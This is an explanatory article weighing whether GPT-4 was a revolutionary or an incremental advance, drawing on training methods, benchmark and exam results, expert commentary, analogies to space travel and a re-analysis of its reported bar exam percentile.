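# Was GPT-4 a revolution or an incremental improvement? The expert disagreement and the evidence

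## What GPT-4 was, and three meanings of "revolution"

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. People use such models to answer questions, write and program. The American company OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after launching ChatGPT, the chatbot that made these models famous. Some experts called GPT-4 a historic leap, and others called it a better version of the same thing. The model is no longer in service. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in 2025, and the company's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 as the date outside developers would lose access too. Experts still disagree about GPT-4, partly because "revolution" can mean at least three things, and each meaning requires different evidence.

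### How such a model learns

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. The training loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, the model learns whatever helps prediction, including grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning.

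The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it pointed out that the training data contain both right and wrong solutions to maths problems, and both strong and weak reasoning. A base model can continue a question with any of these.

Developers therefore add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to the same request, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 produced new answers, the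 reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3's parameters to favour answers that scored well.

Contractors preferred the answers of an adjusted model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so a model can seem much better to users without further pretraining. RLHF did little for exam performance. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base and adjusted versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. But RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that offers tempting false answers, where the base model was only slightly better than its predecessor.

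### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type, but almost the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2. The team described its approach as a fairly straightforward scaling up of model size, data and length of training. GPT-3 drew attention because it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. Its context window, the amount of text it could take into account at once, was 2,048 tokens.

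OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5 in early 2022 and later described it as a "test run" of a rebuilt training system. Developers had been using some models in the GPT-3.5 series for months, under names such as text-davinci-002, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free preview running on a model from the series. When ChatGPT appeared, AIwire (2022) noted that OpenAI had never announced GPT-3.5.

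GPT-4 accepted longer inputs than GPT-3.5, and it accepted images as well as text. The standard version had a context window of 8,192 tokens, and a version with limited access had 32,768, or about 50 pages. Scientific American's *What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do* described a demonstration in which an OpenAI employee sketched a simple website and the model wrote working code for it from the picture. At launch, only one OpenAI partner had access to image input. ChatGPT subscribers, who paid $20 a month, got the text version and could switch between it and GPT-3.5.

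Test results also improved. OpenAI publicised GPT-4's scores on exams for humans and reported results on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). GPT-4 answered 86.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. In a blind comparison on 5,214 real user requests, raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of them. OpenAI wrote that the difference "can be subtle" in casual conversation and that it showed on more complex tasks. It also acknowledged that GPT-4, like earlier GPT models, produced hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), made reasoning errors and did not learn from experience.

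OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3. Brown and colleagues had published GPT-3's parameter count, layer count, 300 billion training tokens and a table of data sources, in which filtered web pages made up 60% of the training mix. For GPT-4, OpenAI confirmed that the model was a Transformer, the network design behind every GPT model, and that it was pretrained on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, and further details of the data and method. It did report that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. Outsiders could measure GPT-4's performance, but without the missing details they could not tell how much of the gain came from size, better data or an unpublished technique.

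### A gain far above the earlier trend

One thing people mean by a revolution is a break in a curve. The research group AI Impacts has a precise version of this idea. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, covers 38 historical trends, from ship sizes to chess programs. A discontinuity, in its terms, is abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would have led one to expect, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

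discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ (past yearly rate) − years elapsed

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year until it reached 600 five years ago, and it now stands at 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity moderate if it was more than ten years and large if it was a hundred or more. It called one robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

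GPT-4 would count as a revolution in this sense if its scores were well ahead of the trend on several measures with a well-established history. Scores on the trend line would count against the claim, and so would rival models close behind. The size of a gain alone doesn't show whether it beat the trend. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-4's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) was 36 times GPT-3's. Epoch AI also describes that gain as consistent with the longer trend, because the trend was exponential.

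Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity can depend on both the trend curve and the measure chosen. For the tonnage of British warships, AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities of more than ten years against linear or exponential trends, but none against a hyperbolic one. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but the evidence on their cost-effectiveness is weak and shows no clear progress.

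Discontinuities are hard to measure on language-model benchmarks because the benchmarks are young and have a ceiling. The best GPT-3 score on MMLU in 2020 was 43.9%. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for Chinchilla, a model from the AI company DeepMind. Scores had risen by at least 12 percentage points a year. Ten years at that rate would add more than 120 points on a scale that ends at 100, so no model could have produced even a "moderate" discontinuity in raw MMLU accuracy. A fair test of GPT-4 has to look for jumps equal to months or a few years of progress, preferably on measures without a ceiling.

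### A new kind of ability, or a new way of working

A model can fall exactly on a trend line and still do something that no earlier model could do. The best evidence for this kind of revolution would be a task that GPT-4 can do but every earlier model fails, regardless of prompting or extra training. A new mechanism inside the model would also count. Partial success by earlier or smaller models, or scores that rise gradually with model size, would count against it.

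MMLU shows how hard this is to judge. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on its four-option questions. The three smaller models scored about 25%, the same as guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%. The team also tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained further on other question-answering tasks. It scored 48.9%, higher than the largest GPT-3, which was sixteen times its size. Much of the apparent size threshold therefore came from how GPT-3 had been trained and prompted. Brown and colleagues also found fairly smooth improvement with size on most of their tasks.

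Image input is the clearest candidate for a new feature in GPT-4, since GPT-3.5 had nothing like it. It was new within OpenAI's GPT product line, but whether it was new to the field depends on what other companies' models could already do with images. Everything OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4's method suggests continuity: the same Transformer family, the same prediction task, and the same kind of human feedback. However, OpenAI did not publish the details that would reveal a new method.

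### A change in work and society

The third claim is about GPT-4's effects outside the laboratory. The relevant measures are how many people use the model and keep using it, how much faster or better they work with it, and what happens to jobs, wages and spending. The claim would be weak for GPT-4 in particular if people tried the model and went back to their old habits, or if the changes had already begun with GPT-3.5.

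Early adoption suggests that GPT-4 was useful in practice. Obsolete's retrospective article *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* described GPT-3.5 as useful for little beyond a proof of concept and GPT-4 as the model that appeared "actually useful". It pointed to organisations that built GPT-4 into their products, including Duolingo, Khan Academy, Morgan Stanley and Stripe. Their adoption shows that they expected a benefit, but is little evidence that they got one. The scientist and author Gary Marcus told Scientific American at the time that a real product is hard to build even when a demo is easy, and that he expected continued hallucination to limit what GPT-4 was good for.

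Inventions take time to spread, which complicates the test further. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, though penicillin is widely considered a major drug. A smooth curve in a social statistic is weak evidence against an invention's importance, especially in the first year or two.

Two people who disagreed about whether ChatGPT was a revolution could both have been right, because the answer depends on which of the three meanings they used. OpenAI (2022) reports that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT and only slight differences in how it collected the data, starting from a model it had finished months before. The engineering was incremental, but ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months and started a worldwide rush into AI.

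### The choice of baseline

Each of these claims compares GPT-4 with something, and people often leave the something unstated. The MMLU scores show how much it matters.

| Baseline | MMLU score | GPT-4's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 43.9% | 42.5 |
| Expert forecast for June 2023 | 63.4% | 23.0 |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | 67.6% | 18.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | 16.4 |
| Best rival without special tuning (Google's U-PaLM) | 70.7% | 15.7 |
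| Best rival of any kind (Google's Flan-PaLM) | 75.2% | 11.2 |

GPT-4 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-3, but GPT-3.5 had already covered about 60% of that distance, so GPT-3.5 was the bigger step in points. The two steps were more alike in how much they reduced errors. GPT-3 got 56.1% of the questions wrong, GPT-3.5 got 30.0% wrong and GPT-4 got 13.6% wrong, so each step cut the errors roughly in half. Neither way of counting is the correct one, although Epoch AI reasonably points out that improving from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than improving from 50% to 55%.

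The forecast in the table is evidence for both sides. GPT-4 beat it by 23 points, three months before its date, which suggests GPT-4 surprised experts. But Chinchilla had already passed the forecast a year before GPT-4's release, so forecasters had underestimated the whole field.

Release dates can mislead too. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3 but only fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, so the millions of people whose first language model was ChatGPT saw a very fast improvement. The underlying work was slower. OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5 in early 2022 and GPT-4 that August, then spent about six months adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it to the public.

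The right baseline for GPT-4 depends on the claim. A claim that it broke the trend requires comparing it with the sequence of best models from any company, plotted at their actual dates. A claim that it had a new ability requires comparing it with the strongest earlier model under that model's best prompting and tuning, so GPT-3 can't represent all earlier models. A claim about its effects on work requires comparing it with GPT-3.5, which people could already use for free when GPT-4 came out.

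## The first verdicts and the "Moon to Mars" comparison

Early reactions to GPT-4 ranged from awe to disappointment. Linda Heimisdottir, an executive at the Icelandic language-technology company Miðeind, tested the model before its release and called it "basically mind-blowing", according to BigDataWire's *Media roundup GPT-4's big debut* (2023). Gary Marcus called it both amazing and a failure. The experts who gave reasons disagreed less than their headlines suggest, because some judged the research behind the model and others its likely effects.

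### A better model of the same kind

Two days after the release, Marcel Scharth of the University of Sydney judged GPT-4 to be "evolution not revolution". OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it built the model, but Scharth (2023) thought all the signs pointed to a scaled-up GPT-3.5 with safety improvements rather than a new research paradigm. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 in some exams, including English language and art history. He also cited a test in which human judges preferred GPT-4's answers about 61% of the time, below the 70.2% in OpenAI's technical report.

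Image input did not change Scharth's mind, as it was not new to the field. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft had released Kosmos-1, a language model that also accepted images, and Google had extended its PaLM model to take in images and robot sensor data. Scharth did think GPT-4 was more reliable than earlier GPT models. He wrote in The Conversation that he expected it to prolong a debate over whether more data and resources would eventually make language models truthful, or whether researchers needed a different approach.

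Marcus had taken a side in that debate long before. In an essay republished by Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, he conceded that GPT-4 did astonishingly well on standardised tests but found it "only quantitatively better" than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He wrote that it had more or less the same limits, and that users still could not rely on it to guide robots or scientific discovery. Microsoft's Bing search engine already ran on GPT-4 and hallucinated even when it had current search results to draw on. He concluded that massive scaling had not led to a revolution so far. He also objected to OpenAI's secrecy, because nobody could explain the model's successes or predict its failures without knowing its size, design or training data.

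Marcus's earlier work shows what he would have counted as an improvement in quality. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) criticised the training of neural networks with many layers, the family of methods to which GPT models belong. He argued that these networks were good only at interpolation, which means finding answers that lie between known training examples, and not at extrapolation, which means going beyond them. For example, he cited an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted a distracting sentence into the passages of a reading test. The average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%, although the passages still contained the right answers. By this standard, a higher exam score is a change in kind only if the model also answers correctly when someone alters the question.

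His verdict on GPT-4 therefore followed from a theory he had held for a decade. In his November 2012 New Yorker article, *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, he pointed out that deep learning systems lacked abstract knowledge about what objects are and how people use them. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall".

*Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, reviewed the individual failures Marcus had picked out. In January 2020 he published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 solved most of them. He then published fifteen problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. These results show that his examples did not mark a fixed limit. They are weaker evidence that GPT-4 could extrapolate, because it may have trained on the published questions.

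Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a blog post from June 2022, disputed the theory itself. In the post's reconstruction, Marcus argues that a system that makes ridiculous mistakes must lack a specific skill, a model of the world, and that more data cannot supply it. The post replied that people have no clean model of the world either, only messy habits of thought that come close to one when they work well. If that is right, a network could also get closer gradually, and there would be no sharp line between "better in quantity" and "better in quality".

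### A bigger change for the public than for researchers

Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, separated research from public use. She was discussing generative AI, which produces text or images, rather than GPT-4 in particular. She told a World Economic Forum podcast in spring 2023 that she had seen a lot of evolution over decades in the field, and that she did not see "really a big change" in the research this time because the techniques were incremental. For her, the game changer was that anyone could now use the results through a very simple interface. People had already been using AI in almost everything they did online, but mostly without noticing. Rossi did say that AI systems, which had earlier become good at interpreting speech and text, could now produce content too.

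Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar answer in an interview that March. He described progress as a continual exponential curve with no single turning point. If he had to pick a moment, he said, he would pick ChatGPT, which came out fifteen weeks before GPT-4. He added that the underlying model wasn't what had mattered about ChatGPT.

In the same podcast as Rossi, Pascale Fung, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said that generative AI was older than deep learning, and that recent models were far more powerful because they had far more data and parameters. She warned listeners not to rely on them for facts, and thought that taming them for uses such as medical care might take a year or might take "another paradigm shift". A few weeks later, at a World Economic Forum meeting in Tianjin, she sounded more like an enthusiast than a sceptic, speaking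 of a revolution "beyond the industrial revolution" and perhaps a "quantum jump in human civilisation".

Fung's two statements are compatible because one describes how the models work and what they still lack, while the other predicts what AI will do to society. But she gave no measurements to support the prediction, and like Rossi, she was talking about more than GPT-4.

### "The age of AI has begun"

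Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the boldest claim about effects. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, an essay of 21 March 2023, he wrote that two demonstrations of technology in his lifetime had struck him as revolutionary. The first was the graphical user interface, which he saw in 1980 and which became the basis of Windows. The second was in September 2022, when OpenAI gave its model 60 multiple-choice questions from an advanced high-school biology exam. The model answered 59 correctly, and an outside expert gave it the top grade for the whole exam. Somebody then asked it what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given. The model was almost certainly GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training the month before.

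Gates drew his conclusion about the model's effects from evidence of what it could do. IAPP's *Gates calls AI advancements revolutionary* (2023) quotes him as ranking AI with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the Internet and the mobile phone, and as predicting that entire industries would reorient around it. Prakash (2023), in *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'*, described the revolutionary technology as AI tools such as ChatGPT, a wider category than GPT-4. According to *GatesNotes*, a summary that a reader posted online, Gates thought the advances of the previous few months had not made the problem of controlling AI any more urgent.

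An impressive demonstration is weak evidence of an industrial revolution, and Gates had ties to Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner. His own comparison to the graphical interface also suggests that a revolution could take years. He saw the interface in 1980, but Microsoft didn't release the first version of Windows until 1985.

In *On overexcitable children*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, defended GPT-4 with a parable. In it, the Wright brothers fly their aeroplane around an Ohio cornfield while farm children gawk and their parents explain why it is nothing special. The parents call the machine a brittle toy that only seems to fly and reveals nothing about how birds do it. They complain that the inventors are keeping the details secret, so nobody can know what to make of it, and they add that hot-air balloons have existed for more than a century.

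In the comments under the post, Aaronson said that the linguist Noam Chomsky and his allies had provoked it, but several of the parents' complaints, including the one about secrecy, match those of Marcus. One reader objected that Chomsky was asking a different question, how humans produce language, and that a useful machine might not help answer it.

Aaronson's view of the method was close to Scharth's. He told a reader that the ideas behind GPT were conceptually easier than Shor's algorithm, a procedure for quantum computers, and that the system worked mostly because of "the sheer scale of the model and the training data". He thought perhaps the deepest lesson of 73 years of AI research was that if a machine comes to understand something, it will be because people gave it a general learning rule and vast numbers of examples, without having to work out what understanding is. He also pointed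 to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had bet against rapid progress and publicly admitted his mistake after GPT-4 earned an A on his exam.

The parable is persuasive because everyone knows that aviation succeeded. Other readers offered less favorable precedents. One thought current AI resembled aircraft before the Wrights, when nobody had yet discovered the right wing shape. Another recalled that Ford began work in the 1920s on a small plane for every family, which never caught on.

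Two prominent researchers shared Aaronson's sense that something had changed. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft, said in Microsoft's *The Physics of AI with Sébastien Bubeck* that GPT-4 "really understood something". According to Chace, in *GPT-4, commotion and controversy*, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had previously thought it would take at least 20 and possibly 50 years to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. He gave a shorter estimate in an interview around the time of the release.

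### Which verdicts contradict each other

| Expert | Subject | A new kind of method or ability? | A change in work and society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharth | GPT-4 | No: a scaled-up GPT-3.5 | Arguably incremental in many practical uses |
| Marcus | GPT-4 | No: better only in quantity | Nobody can predict it |
| Rossi | Generative AI | Incremental techniques, but a new ability to produce content | Yes, because everybody can use it |
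| Fung | Generative AI | Far more powerful because of data and size | Yes, beyond the Industrial Revolution |
| Gates | AI, after a demonstration of GPT | No clear view | Yes, as fundamental as the Internet |
| Aaronson | GPT-4 | The method no, the ability yes | Yes, as users are won over one at a time |

None of the six compared GPT-4 with a measured trend, so the table has no column for a gain above the earlier trend. Hinton and Caplan changed their minds, which shows that GPT-4 exceeded some experts' expectations, but those expectations may have been too low for the whole field, as they were for MMLU.

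Scharth and Gates could both be right, since a scaled-up GPT-3.5 could still reorganise whole industries. Rossi held both views. Gates and Marcus disagreed about effects, but only about how much anyone could know. Gates made a confident forecast, while Marcus wrote that OpenAI's secrecy left everyone in an extremely poor position to make one.

The direct contradiction is between Marcus and both Aaronson and Bubeck. Marcus and Aaronson differed over which evidence counts. Marcus judged the model by its errors, arguing that a system with real understanding would not make them. Aaronson predicted that people would change their minds when they saw it succeed at a task they had designed themselves and cared about. Each chose the evidence that favoured his view. A better test would take tasks that GPT-4 could do, change them in ways that were new to it, and measure how far its accuracy fell.

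### The Moon landing and the ladder

Several commentators compared these models to space travel. Jiang, in *ChatGPT is a 'moon landing' moment for AI, Chinese experts say*, reports that two computer scientists at an online panel in China discussed whether ChatGPT was a "moon landing" for AI. Yuan Jinghui, the founder of the start-up OneFlow, thought it was, because he saw language as the jewel in the crown of human intelligence. Duan Yitao, the chief scientist of the education company Youdao, agreed that it was a huge step. He thought earlier technology of this kind had contained little real artificial intelligence, and that ChatGPT had brought the real thing one step closer. Both were talking about ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, so the advance they described came before GPT-4.

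*Quelling questionable quandaries with GPT-4*, a column in the South African news outlet Daily Maverick, applied the comparison to GPT-4 and extended it to Mars. It described the model as "something akin to the moon landing", less for its scientific importance than for the way it would grip people's imaginations. The columnist, who had heard the 1969 landing on the radio at the age of ten and found it a little boring, now considered the Moon missions "a bit of a bust". People had assumed that a trip to Mars would follow within a few years, but it never did, because the Moon is only 384,400 km away and Mars, by the column's figure, is 150 million km away. By this analogy, the next stage after GPT-4 may never come.

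In Marcus's version of the comparison, nobody has reached the Moon yet. He wrote in 2012 that deep learning was a better ladder, "but a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He returned to the saying in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, in a presentation titled *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*. He spoke of "ever-taller ladders" and said that the Moon stood for AGI. He thought the ladders lacked abstraction, reasoning, the ability to understand a whole sentence from its parts, and a reliable store of facts. His earlier essay on GPT-4 ended by echoing Neil Armstrong, calling the model a giant step for hype but not necessarily for science or humanity.

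The idea behind the ladder is older than Marcus's article. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recounts a remark by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared claims of progress in AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. His brother, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, used the remark to illustrate the "first-step fallacy", the belief that every improvement, however trivial, lies on a continuous path to real AI. Hubert Dreyfus thought that people who made such claims overlooked the obstacle of common sense. Mitchell's recent examples of these claims included a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence".

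### Three ways to read "Moon to Mars"

Someone who compares the step from earlier models to GPT-4 with going from the Moon to Mars could be referring to the distance, the vehicle, or the fact that people reached the Moon but have not gone on to Mars. Each reading implies a different prediction.

If the comparison is about distance, it means GPT-4's advance was vastly larger than the one before it, about 390 times as large by the column's figures (150,000,000 ÷ 384,400). GPT-4 would then be a revolution in the sense of a broken trend, with rivals far behind and huge jumps on any measure that has no ceiling. The ratio is unreliable, because the distance between Earth and Mars varies from about 55 million to 400 million km, which gives anything from about 140 to about 1,000. Language models also have no standard unit of progress equivalent to a kilometre. Measured in MMLU points, GPT-4 was a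 smaller step than GPT-3.5 had been.

The comparison could also mean that the same kind of vehicle went further. A spacecraft coasts most of the way, so distance is a poor guide to the rocket it needs. Leaving low Earth orbit takes roughly 3.1 km/s of extra speed for the Moon and roughly 3.6 km/s for Mars. The length of the journey is a bigger problem, since a crew would have to survive for months. On this reading, GPT-4's familiar training method, with more data and computing power, should make new tasks possible without any new mechanism. Old weaknesses should shrink gradually, and the next model should improve in the same way.

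Comments by OpenAI's researchers at the launch fit this reading. Kahn (2023) interviewed several of them for *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*. Jakub Pachocki attributed part of the gain in accuracy to a larger model and more data, and Ryan Lowe said that the fine-tuning had drawn partly on feedback from ChatGPT's users. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, called GPT-4 "the latest manifestation" of a recipe the company already had. Epoch AI later found dramatic benchmark gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By GPT-5, however, OpenAI had added a training stage for step-by-step reasoning, so the method was no longer quite the same.

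Marcus's ladder also gets higher each time, but it can never reach the destination. A ladder and a rocket both gain height at first, so GPT-4's higher scores could not show which of the two it was. If it was a ladder, certain failures should remain however large the models become, whereas if it was a rocket, they should keep shrinking. In December 2025 Marcus still held that language models were useful but were not delivering the promised revolution and probably never would, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

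Finally, the comparison could mean that GPT-4 was a first success with no sequel, as the Daily Maverick columnist worried. In that case, no later model would surpass it. This was a reasonable view for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks, for about that long. No later model had kept the lead for even a third of that time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks.

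The prediction of no sequel was wrong about what models can do. In that respect, the years since GPT-4 look more like aviation after the Wright brothers than space travel after Apollo. Rivals needed a year to catch up, which gives some support to the distance reading, but could also mean that few companies were competing seriously in 2023.

### The rumour of 100 trillion parameters

The Daily Maverick columnist was awed partly by GPT-4's supposed size. The column said that the model had about 100 trillion parameters, almost as many as the human brain has neural connections, and was therefore "about 100 times more powerful" than GPT-3. The arithmetic is wrong, since 100 trillion is about 571 times GPT-3's 175 billion. More importantly, the figure was an unfounded rumour, and OpenAI had still not revealed the model's size in mid-2026. Altman had tried to lower expectations in January 2023,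 when he called the "GPT-4 rumor mill" ridiculous and said that people were "begging to be disappointed", as Kahn recalled.

A size of 100 trillion parameters was implausible for a model that OpenAI was selling access to for $20 a month. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, that many parameters take up 200 terabytes. One copy of the model would have filled the memory of roughly 2,500 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, which was among the largest capacities then in wide use.

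The number was attractive because it seemed to connect the model to the human brain. Astral Codex Ten had used 100 trillion as a figure for the brain in a 2022 argument about how ability grows with size, warning that it was "irresponsible". Readers who saw the same number attached to GPT-4 could easily conclude that OpenAI had built something on the scale of a human brain. Another huge jump also seemed natural because GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

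Figures like this made it seem as if a vast leap had been measured. A factor of 571 is even larger than the 390 in the comparison with Mars. But parameter count is a poor measure of ability. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as GPT-3, but scored almost 24 points higher on MMLU.

Inflated expectations could also make GPT-4 look worse than it was. Anyone who believed the rumour would have thought that OpenAI had used 571 times as many parameters to gain only 16 points over GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a very small improvement for such an increase in size. Marcus compared GPT-4 with enthusiasts' promises as well as with earlier models, and called it a failure partly because it was not the "massive win" for scaling predicted in internet memes.

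## GPT-4's exam scores and what re-examination found

The best evidence for a leap in March 2023 came from exams written for people. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the bar exam, the test American lawyers take to qualify. OpenAI put that score in the top 10% of test-takers and GPT-3.5's score of 213 in the bottom 10%. Later checks upheld most of the improvement over GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4's top-10% ranking.

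### Large gains on most exams, none on others

OpenAI published 34 exam results each for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 scored higher on 26. The table shows some of the largest gains and some of the weakest results, with OpenAI's estimate of each score's percentile among human test-takers. AP exams are university-level tests for American high-school students, graded from 1 to 5.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
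|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
| LSAT, for law-school admission | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| US biology olympiad semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0th–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| GRE Writing, for graduate admission | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| AP English Language | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
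| AMC 10, a school maths contest | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces programming contests | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tied on seven exams. GPT-3.5 already had the top grade on three of them. The other four (GRE Writing, the two English exams and AP World History) all include essays. GPT-4 ranked with the best students in the biology olympiad, but on the AMC 10 it got only five of 25 multiple-choice questions right, about what guessing would produce.

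To calculate the Codeforces ratings, OpenAI entered each model in ten recent contests of about six problems and allowed ten attempts per problem. It converted the results into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. In about half of the simulations the model solved nothing and got a rating of zero, which lowered the averages. GPT-4's rating in its best contest was about 1,300, and GPT-3.5's was about 1,000.

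The gain on MMLU, from 70.0% to 86.4%, carried over to other languages. OpenAI machine-translated the questions into 26 languages, and in 24 of them, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier models had scored in English. A model that had only memorised English test questions would probably not have scored that well in translation.

The largest gain on a standard benchmark was on GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 57.1% to 92.0%. But OpenAI had added practice problems from the benchmark to GPT-4's training data, and advised readers not to treat the score as a pure test of general ability.

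### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent, publicly available official exams or on practice exams from study books it had bought. For multiple-choice sections, staff showed the model a few worked examples, asked it for an explanation, and took its answer from that explanation. They tuned this procedure on one set of exams and then ran most of the reported exams once.

The model got one attempt at each written answer. One or two outside contractors with experience marking formal essays graded those, and OpenAI graded the other written answers using the official marking guides. OpenAI then combined the marks by each exam's published method, or the nearest approximation, and looked up the percentile in tables of human scores. Where a grade covered a range of percentiles, OpenAI's chart showed the lower end, so a 5 in AP Biology, the highest grade, appears as the 85th percentile.

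The bar exam was an exception, run by OpenAI's collaborators at Casetext, a legal technology company, and CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford University. According to Tech Brew (2024), a separate paper gave GPT-4's score as 297, enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam.

### Which test-takers GPT-4 beat

The Uniform Bar Exam has two halves, each worth 200 points. The first is 200 multiple-choice questions, and the second is six essays and two longer practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 on the first half and 140 on the second, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at or near 270.

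Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, first looked for the source of GPT-4's reported 90th percentile. OpenAI's report cited official score tables for its percentiles, but none covered the bar exam, and the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The only lead was in a draft by the team that had run the test, where a footnote mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting.

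The best-known charts of this kind came from Illinois, whose own exam was similar. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. However, most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Against the July group, GPT-4's score falls to about the 68th percentile.

The July group also includes people retaking the exam, about 23% of the total nationally. Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates, but nobody publishes their full range of scores, so he estimated it. He assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Their mean on the multiple-choice half is 143.8, and examiners scale the essays to match, so he took 287.6 as the mean for the whole exam. He got the spread from the pass rate in New York:

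standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) ÷ *z*

Here *z* is the point on a standard bell curve where the share of people below it equals the share who failed the exam. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, or at the 62nd percentile.

Finally, he compared GPT-4 with people who had passed. About 31% of his estimated distribution lies below 270, the passing score he used, so GPT-4 beats (62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31), or 45%, of those who passed. The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its tables give 45%.

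| Comparison group | GPT-3.5, whole exam | GPT-4, whole exam | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 2nd | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 0th | 45th | 69th | 15th |

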